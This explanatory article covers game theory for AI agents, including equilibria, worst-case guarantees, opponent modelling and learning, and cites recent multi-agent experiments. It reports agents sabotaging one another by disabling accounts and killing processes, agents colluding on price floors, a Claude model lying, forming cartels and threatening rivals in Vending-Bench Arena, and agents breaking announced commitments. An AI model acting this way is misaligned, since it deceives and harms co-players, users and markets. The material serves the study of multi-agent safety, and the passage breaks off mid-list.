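# Game theory for AI agents that predict, influence, cooperate with and resist other agents

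## Games, strategies and worst-case guarantees

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have used it since the 1940s, and political scientists and biologists later applied it to arms races and animal contests. More recently it has been applied to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most of them are now built on a large language model. Several agents may act in one market or codebase on behalf of people who want different things. Each agent's results then depend on what the others do, and its designer controls only that agent.

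Such encounters already happen. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists trading agents that negotiate on market platforms, personal assistants that schedule appointments and cyber-defence systems that coordinate their responses. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time or its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got 2.68 dollars more as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer, on goods with a median price of 12 dollars. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. In a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for staff in six offices,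 and the choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

When agents' goals conflict, the result can be worse than a bad price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of one model, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language but not told about the others. The copies soon mistook one another for saboteurs and began sabotaging each other, disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

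Developers still mostly train agents as if they were alone. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that public information shows only one kind of multi-agent training, in which labs train agents to work as subordinates of an orchestrating agent. This is very different from training among rivals. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which an automated negotiator trained only in isolated negotiations closed far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. Training the same design against rivals prevented that collapse, but the new version then failed because the input values it received in use did not match those it had seen in training.

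### Two games

A formal game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the simplest games, all players choose once, simultaneously. A payoff is a number representing everything the player cares about in that outcome, so if a player cares about fairness, its payoffs already reflect that. The other agents in the game are the player's co-players, and they are also its opponents where their interests conflict.

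In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. The matcher wins a point if the coins show the same side and loses a point if they differ. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game both can gain or both can lose, and the best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers here are the ones that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave to language-model agents in a benchmark of cooperation:

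| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has these payoffs from here on, except where an experiment used others.

A player using a *mixed strategy* picks each action with some probability, and the payoff of interest is then the average over many plays. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q, the agent's average payoff is 1 − p + 2q. The dilemma follows from this formula, because cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

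A *best response* is the strategy that gives the highest payoff against a given strategy of the others. If the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, the matcher's best response is to always show heads, for an average payoff of 0.4 a round. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always the best response because it gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the co-player does.

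A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if mixed strategies are allowed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Matching pennies also has just one, in which both players choose heads half the time; if either favored one side, the other could exploit it. When Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play one-shot versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

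### What an agent can guarantee

The *security value* of a game is the highest average payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. An agent can compute it by finding the most damaging reply to each of its strategies, then choosing the strategy with the best worst case.

In matching pennies, if the matcher shows heads with probability p, its average payoff is 2p − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent shows tails. Each is the negative of the other, so the worst case is below zero unless p is one half, where both are zero. The matcher's security value is therefore 0, and a fair coin toss secures it. This guarantee requires no memory and no theory of the opponent, and it holds even against an opponent who knows the strategy and has unlimited computing power, provided the toss stays secret. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games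 the opponent can also hold the agent down to its security value, which is therefore also called the *value* of the game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability p averages 3 − p against a cooperator and 1 − p against a defector. The worst case is 1 − p, which is greatest when p is zero, so the security value is 1 and always defecting guarantees it.

*Exploitability* is how far a strategy's payoff falls below the security value when the opponent plays its own best response. A matcher who shows heads 70% of the time loses 0.4 a round on average to an opponent who always shows tails, so this strategy's exploitability is 0.4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with probability p has exploitability p, so always cooperating has exploitability 1.

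How much an agent gives up by playing safe depends on the game. In matching pennies, tossing a coin gives up nothing against a strong opponent, because no strategy can expect more than 0 against one. Against someone who always shows heads, the coin toss still earns 0, while always showing heads would earn 1. But always showing heads is also as exploitable as a strategy can be, so the play that gains most from a belief about the opponent also loses most if the belief is wrong. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that both play safe get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating, so they give something up for the guarantee even when both reason perfectly.

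Worst-case reasoning can also be too pessimistic in general-sum games, because a co-player may have to harm itself to do an agent the most harm. In Chicken, with the payoffs in Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, both get 0; if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1; if both drive on, both get −10. An agent can guarantee itself at least −1, its security value, by always swerving. But a co-player that is sure the agent will drive on does best by swerving, so an agent that drives on risks −10 only if its co-player is reckless, mistaken or committed to driving on.

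### Repeated play and learning

Many interactions are repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round and can react to what they have seen. Tewolde and colleagues follow the usual convention of tossing a biased coin after each round to decide whether play continues, which gives a fixed *continuation probability*. At a probability of 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average. The coin keeps the players from knowing which round is last. If both knew, they would defect in that round, as in a single game. Cooperating in the round before would then have no effect on the last round, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

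Two strategies recur in this literature. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the co-player defects once, and then defects in every later round. Against grim trigger at a continuation probability of 0.8, steady cooperation earns 2 points per round for an average of five rounds, or 10 in total. Immediate defection earns 3 points once and then 1 point per round for an average of four more rounds, or 7 in total. Cooperation is now a best response, and two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium.

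In the worst case, tit-for-tat's total also never falls more than one point below the 1 point per round that constant defection guarantees. Tit-for-tat loses a point when the opponent defects while it cooperates. Before that can happen again, the opponent must cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which gives tit-for-tat back 3 points.

Few agents start with strategies as neat as these; most acquire them by training. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent has a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. After the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, a gradient update shifts those numbers a small step in the direction that raises average reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff 1 − p + 2q falls at the same rate as p increases, whatever the co-player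 does, so each update makes the agent cooperate less. In matching pennies, the direction that raises reward depends on how the opponent plays. If both players learn, the matcher keeps moving toward the side the opponent favours while the opponent keeps moving away from the side the matcher favours, and their probabilities circle the 50–50 point. With steps of any fixed size, they drift outward from it.

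### Why equilibrium does not settle what to do

In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can compute an equilibrium strategy and safely install it in an agent. Standard optimisation methods find such a strategy quickly, and any equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, even if the opponent has a different equilibrium in mind.

General-sum games have none of these properties. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves, another in which the second does, and a third in which each drives on with probability one tenth, so they crash one time in a hundred. If each driver plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both drive on and get −10. Clifton also gives the Stag Hunt, where two hunters who both go for the stag get 3 each, two who both settle for less get 1 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting the stag and both settling for less are equilibria.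 Repeating a game makes a vast range of payoffs possible in equilibrium, by the results known as the folk theorem. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as Tewolde and colleagues point out. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, treat the choice among equilibria as an open problem for AI agents.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium may be a poor guide to play. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that provide a service together. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality plus a small bonus, which is 4 for the agent that picked the lower level or 2 each if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive to undercut applies at 6 and 6, 5 and 5, and so on down, so the only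 equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each gets 2. Both agents want almost exactly what their designers want, which is high quality, but typical learning methods that consider only an agent's own payoff would still lead them to 0 and 0.

Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Computer scientists proved in the 2000s that finding an equilibrium in a general-sum game, even with two players, is complete for a class of problems named PPAD. A fast method for all such games would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class, including some for which researchers have found no fast method despite decades of work. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that two-player equilibria are easier to compute in repeated games than in one-shot games, though the picture is more complicated with three or more players.

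Finally, the co-player may not play as the theory predicts. Clifton warns that advanced AI systems may follow a messy mix of decision rules that no payoff function describes well. In a small example of this, GPT-4o recognised in some of Tewolde and colleagues' tests that one action was best whatever the other players did, but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. Departures from the predicted play can also benefit the agents at others' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents with identical costs compete on price, a setting where the one-shot equilibrium is to sell at about cost. The agents agreed on price floors by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board when they had none. Because the game was repeated, high prices could also have been an equilibrium, so a regulator who knew the theory could not have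 predicted from it which outcome would occur.

### Predicting, influencing, cooperating, resisting

An agent that interacts with other agents therefore has four tasks. It has to predict what a co-player will do, influence what the co-player does next (especially if the co-player learns), cooperate when both can gain, and resist hostile opponents. These opponents include adversarial policies, which are agents trained solely to beat one particular victim. Getting better at one task can make an agent worse at another.

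An agent that adapts to others can be led by one that doesn't. *Cooperative Agents*, a curriculum from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses a game in which two friends choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the first friend gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go separately, both get 0. Suppose the first friend learns from rewards and the second always goes to Stravinsky. The first is never rewarded for choosing Bach, so it learns the best response, which is to choose Stravinsky, and the second then gets 2 every time. An agent that never adapts can't be led this way, but it can miss gains that adapting would bring. The coin-tossing matcher wins nothing on average from an opponent who always shows heads, and two friends who each insist on their preferred concert always get 0.

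Resistance and cooperation also conflict over trust. Anthropic tested whether a model could identify which of four sources was lying, and separately whether groups of four agents could recognise that one member's private information should overturn the apparent consensus. More suspicion helps an agent catch the liar but makes it more likely to dismiss the member with the decisive information, so no single level of trust suits both tasks. The conflict is not absolute, since Mythos 5 did best on both tests. Its groups found the right answer about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models.

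Training a model to resist adversarial agents can also make it mistreat others. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic gave Claude such training, the model lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses. Anthropic blamed that training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic added and removed the two together, the episode does not show how much of the behaviour came from teaching the model to resist.

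## Predicting a co-player from its behaviour

An agent predicts a co-player by using a record of its past moves to estimate the probability of its next one. The rule the agent uses is called its *opponent model*, even when the co-player is friendly. The record only covers situations that have already come up, so every method relies on assumptions to predict behaviour in new ones. Most methods assume that the co-player follows a fixed rule, that this rule belongs to a set the agent knows, and that the co-player is not modelling the agent in return.

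### Counting moves

The simplest method is to count the co-player's past actions. If the opponent in matching pennies has shown heads in 7 of 10 rounds, the matcher puts the chance of heads at 70% and shows heads. Economists call this *fictitious play*. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses it as one possible explanation of play in a game between a worker and an employer. Under this explanation, the worker tracks how often the employer has skipped inspection.

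Ten rounds are not much evidence. The standard error of that 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, and the agent needs about 100 rounds to bring it under 5 points. Confidence sequences give error bounds that hold at every round at once. If the opponent's habits change, old rounds bias the estimate. Giving recent rounds more weight reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier.

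Counting a co-player's past moves has a worse problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that has always cooperated with a tit-for-tat player has only seen that player cooperate. If the agent treats this as a fixed habit, it predicts cooperation whatever it does next, so its best response is to defect. But the co-player's cooperation depended on the agent's own. The agent could learn this by separately counting what the co-player does after each of the agent's moves, but only after it has defected at least once.

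An opponent that keeps the same tally, and knows that the matcher best-responds to it, can work out the matcher's next coin and show the other side. The matcher then loses every round, whereas tossing a coin would guarantee an average payoff of 0. One response is *influence learning*, another candidate model in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, in which the player also estimates what the opponent expects it to do. A parameter sets the weight on this second estimate, and at zero the model is fictitious play again.

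### Weighing a list of types

An agent using Bayesian inference starts with a list of strategies its co-player might be using, called *types*, and a prior probability for each. After each of the co-player's moves, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent's co-player is equally likely to be playing always cooperate, always defect or tit-for-tat, and each strategy errs on 5% of moves. In round 1, the agent defects and the co-player cooperates. In round 2, the co-player defects.

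| Type | Prior | Chance of cooperating in round 1 | Chance of defecting in round 2 | Product of the two chances | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 33.3% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 4.8% |
| Always defect | 33.3% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 4.8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33.3% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 90.5% |

After two moves, the probability that the co-player is playing tit-for-tat rises from one third to about 90%, because either of the other types would have produced those moves only by error. The forecast for round 3 is the average of the three types' predictions, weighted by the posterior. It now depends on the agent's own last move, with a 91% chance of cooperation if the agent cooperated in round 2 and a 9% chance if it defected.

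The method learns quickly when its assumptions hold, but when they fail it can be slow to adjust or confidently wrong. One assumption is that the co-player's type is fixed. With a 5% error rate, each act of cooperation multiplies the odds of "always cooperate" over "always defect" by 19, so ten in a row raise even odds to about six trillion to one. If the co-player then switches to constant defection, it takes ten defections just to bring the odds back to even. A designer can reduce this problem by giving every type a small chance of changing each round.

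Now suppose the co-player's true type is missing from the agent's list. Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, would also cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2, so the agent would again assign 90% to tit-for-tat. If the agent cooperated in round 2, it expects the co-player to cooperate in round 3. The co-player defects instead, which leaves tit-for-tat and "always defect" at 49% each. If the agent cooperates once more and the co-player defects again in round 4, "always defect" reaches 95%. The agent then defects, which is the right reply, but it has concluded that the co-player was hostile from the start when its own defection in round 1 caused the hostility, and it would make the same mistake with the next grim trigger it met.

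### The price of a probe

The defection in round 1 was a *probe*, a move made to see how the co-player reacts. If both sides had cooperated for two rounds instead, the agent would have assigned just under 50% probability to each of "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, and further mutual cooperation would never have distinguished them.

The effect of a probe on an agent's payoff depends on the co-player's strategy. With no errors and a continuation probability of 0.8, steady cooperation earns an expected total of 10 points. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 3 points, then 0, then 2 in each later round, for a total of 9.4, which is 0.6 less than steady cooperation. Against a co-player that always cooperates, the probe gains one point immediately and reveals that the agent can defect forever, for a total of up to 15. Against grim trigger, the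 probe ends cooperation permanently and limits the total to 7.

The agent cannot test for grim trigger before defecting, because that strategy behaves just like the other two as long as the agent cooperates. Whether to probe therefore depends on the agent's prior. If the co-player either always cooperates or plays grim trigger, defecting beats cooperating only when the probability that it always cooperates is above 3/8. The agent cannot learn this probability from the current game beforehand, so it has to estimate it from experience with other co-players.

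### Reasoning in levels

An agent with no record of a co-player's past behaviour can still predict its actions from the game itself by assuming that the co-player reasons a limited number of steps. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player does not think about others, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on.

The standard example is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 22.2 and level 3 14.8, and higher levels approach the equilibrium of 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, people's first guesses averaged about 37, which is between levels 0 and 1.

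Such a forecast needs both a starting point and a number of steps, and a single move may reveal neither. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), language models played the beauty contest, and the largest answered 44.4 at every setting for output randomness. That is two steps down from 100 but less than one step down from 50. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes a bargaining game in which two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, level 1 claims everything else and level 2 claims the original bundle again, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

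In a repeated game the levels apply to whole strategies. In the model of *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), a level-1 player thinks every strategy on a list is equally likely and picks a best response, with some error. With the three types from the Bayesian example, no errors and a 0.8 probability that play continues after each round, always defecting earns 27 points summed over the three possible co-players, tit-for-tat earns 24 and always cooperating earns 20. A level-1 player choosing among these strategies therefore always defects, and a level-2 player expects that and also defects. If grim trigger is added to the list, it ties with always defecting and tit-for-tat at 34 points. The forecast can thus depend on which strategies the modeller lists.

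Zhang and Sarkar tested language models on this kind of reasoning with four games in which each level they tested leads to a different move. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other also gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for 1 less gets a bonus of 8. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) faced opponents from level 0 to level 9. The prompt either described the opponent's level of reasoning or showed 30 of its past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows how often the models chose the one correct move, as a range across the four models.

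| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Request 50 to 70 | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring of five players, each with a bonus tied to its neighbours' numbers | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Two players demand shares of 20 | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they made mistakes in the number of reasoning steps but not in the individual best responses. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, consistently stopped one step short beyond level 4. The models could often infer the level from moves in one game but almost never in another, so success in a single game is weak evidence of a general ability. They also overthought level-0 opponents, correctly identifying the move from the record and then reasoning several steps past it.

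Teo measured how models respond to a forecast separately from the forecast itself, using open-weight Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the public goods game, four players each hold 20 tokens, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 to each of them. Teo gave a model the others' average contribution and recorded what it contributed. For each extra token in that average, the largest model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more, near the human range of 0.5 to 0.7, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed 0.12 to 0.23 more. Over ten rounds of play, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. Even when the prompt marked the last round, the largest model kept contributing at all but one setting. The models responded to others' contributions but did not revise that response, or their forecast, as the game went on. These are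 small, older models, and Teo cites a benchmark in which stronger models did defect in the last round.

### Learned opponent models

In deep reinforcement learning, designers can let a neural network learn what to track. An *encoder* network compresses what the agent has seen into a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, which the agent's policy takes as an extra input. The opponents used in training take the place of a hand-written list of types. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) describes and adopts the usual assumption that the agent meets opponents with unchanging policies, drawn at random from a fixed set.

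Earlier methods trained the embedding to predict different things. Several used the opponent's next action. LIAM also predicted what the opponent currently sees, while OMG predicted a future state of the game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that no single target suits every game, since the next action is all that matters in rock-paper-scissors but not in chess. Their system, MIX, trains four encoders, for the opponent's actions, its observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards, and another network learns how much weight to give each. The researchers compared MIX with three earlier methods and with an agent that had no opponent model, in a small poker game, a pursuit game, a foraging game and a football simulation. MIX matched or beat the others in almost every case. In the pursuit game with similar opponents, OMG did worse than having no opponent model, so training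 a model on the wrong target can lower an agent's score. All the methods generally scored lower against opponents they had not met in training.

An agent can also learn to model others without being told to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The agents used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and were rewarded only for soup. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve, and the agent could assign its partner to either task. After training, simple classifiers could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, even for partners the agent had not played with before. When the researchers swapped the partner for one with the opposite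 strengths halfway through a game, soup production recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

For comparison, one version of the agent trained with a single partner, and another trained with the full range of partners but could not assign tasks. The second version's memory held the least information about partners, less than that of agents trained with only one. This fits the explanation in the paper's title, that an agent learns about a partner when it can act on the information. In a separate test, agents that could not see their partner delivered 9.43 soups a game after training with varied partners, against 5.8 after training with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. These scores show that the agents adapted, but do not by themselves show what the memory contains. The partners followed fixed policies and shared the agent's goal, so none had a reason to mislead it.

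Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, measured the benefit where interests conflict. Two players race for food on a small grid and see only 2 or 5 cells around them. One learner received a map of where its opponent was probably heading, drawn by a network that had learned from where past opponents ended up. The other learner had no such map. On a sparse map with 7 pieces of food, where an even split gives each player 3.5, the forecast added these amounts to the learner's score in settings where both learners trained well:

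| Opponent | Sees 2 cells | Sees 5 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker met in training | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Food-seeker new to the learner | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| Tracker that reacts to the learner | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The tracker knows where everything is and races to whatever food lies nearest the learner. This violates the assumption that the co-player is not modelling the agent, and the benefit of forecasting the co-player nearly vanishes. The paper's explanation is that a forecast of a food-seeker's destination gives the learner new information, while a tracker goes wherever the learner is going, which the learner already knows. On a map dense with food, the forecast was worth at most 0.23 when the plain learner trained well, because losing one piece mattered little.

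Part of the benefit came from training rather than from prediction during play. Under a harder training method, the plain learner often failed to learn, while the learner with the forecast never collapsed. On the sparse map, the latter kept an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 even when the researchers blanked out the forecast in testing. In the well-trained settings, blanking it usually removed the advantage. Each setting had only three training runs, and all the opponents followed hand-written rules.

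### Prediction inside the context window

A language model can also predict a co-player from the transcript in its prompt, with no change to its weights. During training it learns to continue many kinds of text. In a record of play, the early moves are evidence about who is playing, and so about what comes next. A perfect predictor of this kind would do Bayesian inference, with a prior set by its training data.

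In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested how closely three open-weight models follow Bayes' rule when they update their estimate of a fixed opponent in two-action games. They trained simple classifiers to read the estimate from the model's internal activity, then compared each change with the one Bayes' rule requires. Early updates were about the right size. By round 10, the updates were too small, and their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from the models' activity, and the middle ones were the hardest. An opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end and cheating in between.

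The models also made poor use of their own estimates. In about 95% of games, a best response to the model's decoded estimate would have scored higher than the move it made. For Llama 3.1 70B, responding this way would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over its actual play. These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) finds a similar gap between having information and inferring it. Agreement with the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3% when researchers supplied a description of the opponent.

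Reasoning at length helps, but it can also fail. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games of 30 rounds each, with only the most recent ten rounds shown in its prompt. They stopped its reasoning after each sentence to test which opponent it had identified. It recognised constant cooperators and constant defectors early in its reasoning, but had far more trouble with tit-for-tat. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, it ended its reasoning with the wrong opponent, and in 94.6% of these failures it had identified the right one earlier.

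The mistake is self-reinforcing. Once both sides have defected for ten rounds, the visible history fits tit-for-tat and "always defect" equally well, and even a perfect Bayesian could not tell them apart. A reverse probe, in which the model cooperates for two rounds, could separate them. With play continuing at probability 0.8, the probe would gain 3 points in the long run if the opponent was tit-for-tat and lose 1.8 if it always defected. The model mostly kept defecting. This did little harm against an opponent that moved at random. The model identified that opponent only 26% of the time but still played almost optimally, because defection is the best reply to random play. Against grim trigger, defecting ended cooperation permanently.

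### Why announcements are weak evidence

If a co-player can talk, an agent can ask what it will do instead of inferring this from its behaviour. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such answers are. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its real action. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 broke their announcements in 0% to 98.6% of cases, and the rate depended on the game as much as on the model. Opus 4.6 never broke one in a game that rewards matching effort, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one player must accept a lower payoff for everyone's benefit. Where rates were highest, the private plan stated the deviation in more than 90% of cases. The model also generates the plan as text, so this shows only that it wrote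 down the deviation before announcing an action.

An announcement is evidence to a Bayesian only if co-players that will cooperate announce something different from those that won't. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill and each member gains by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word 96.7% of the time, announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Llama agents broke theirs 98.4% of the time, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. An agent that knew which model it faced could have predicted either group's orders almost perfectly by reversing the announcements.

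Llama did believe the announcements when it was surrounded by other models. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62, because they announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, while Llama ordered the cheap one. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else.

A co-player's record of keeping its word is better evidence of what it will do than its announcements are, but a truthful co-player may still defect. When Claude and GPT agents played together in a game where ordering the expensive dish counted as defecting, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive one. The trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but every agent kept defecting and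 earning the same 2 points a round.

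## When learning to predict another agent is possible

The methods in the last section mostly assume a co-player that isn't predicting the agent in return. When both sides predict, the problem becomes circular, because agent A's best policy depends on its forecast of agent B, and B's policy depends on B's forecast of A.

In matching pennies, the two players can't both predict each other's coin perfectly. If they could, the matcher would show the side it expects from the opponent and the opponent would show the side it doesn't expect from the matcher, so the coins would have to be both the same and different. If the players are programs that predict by running each other's code, neither ever reaches a move, because the matcher's program runs the opponent's, which runs the matcher's, and so on. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable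 Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by guessing what his rival thinks that he thinks.

The contradiction disappears if both players randomize evenly, because each can correctly forecast a 50% chance of heads. But a player with this forecast expects to earn the same from heads or tails, so it has no particular reason to randomize. It isn't obvious that players who start out uncertain about each other would ever learn to play this way.

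### A grain of truth

In the last section, an agent misjudged grim trigger because its list of types didn't include that strategy. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that learning leads to equilibrium if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Such a prior contains a *grain of truth*.

A Bayesian forecaster can learn to predict another agent even if it initially gives the agent's true strategy a small probability, because evidence makes up for it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a bound on the forecaster's extra surprise compared with someone who knew the true strategy from the start. If the prior probability of the true strategy is w, the expected total is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the game lasts. For a prior of one in a thousand,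 that is about 10 bits. Forecasting 50% when the true chance is 69% adds about a tenth of a bit of expected surprise, so errors that large occur in fewer than 100 rounds on average, even in an endless game.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers infinitely repeated games where players see every move, know their own payoffs and best-respond to their beliefs about the other players' strategies. Suppose each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Then for any ε > 0, play eventually becomes and stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, where no player could gain more than ε by deviating.

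The forecasts become accurate only about the course that play actually takes. An agent that always cooperates can be wrong forever about how its co-player would respond to a defection. The result still holds in repeated games despite such errors, because the others' strategies can be rewritten to respond to a deviation as the deviator wrongly expects. Nobody deviates, so play stays the same, and the rewritten strategies form an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't determine which of a repeated game's many equilibria the players reach.

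### Why the condition is hard to meet

Each agent's true strategy is a best response to its beliefs, so a list of possible strategies has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small list that does this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the co-player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The list also includes grim trigger, which has no set round. Once either player has defected, the co-player will defect forever, so the agent should too. Before that, the agent only has to choose when to defect, if ever. Its best response is therefore on the list whatever its prior, and two such agents either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

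Adding tit-for-tat to this list can leave it without the agent's best response. Suppose the agent has just defected for the first time and gives tit-for-tat more than a 3/8 chance. With the gains and losses of the reverse probe in the last section, it should cooperate for two rounds to try to make peace, and give up if the attempt fails. No strategy on the list does that. The designer could add one that does, but as Meulemans and colleagues explain, this changes the co-player's beliefs and so its best response, which may then be missing from the list as well.

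Very large lists fail for other reasons. The set of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give each one positive probability. The set of all computable strategies is countable, but a best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable. In matching pennies, for example, if a deterministic program could predict every other program, an opponent could run that predictor and play the opposite of what it predicted.

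### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar turned this difficulty into a theorem in papers of 1997 and 2005. It applies to repeated games like matching pennies, in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse if the opponent sees its move first. The Prisoner's Dilemma falls outside it, since defection is always best in a single round. In Wyeth and colleagues' account, no list of strategies can meet all four of these requirements:

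- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The list stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
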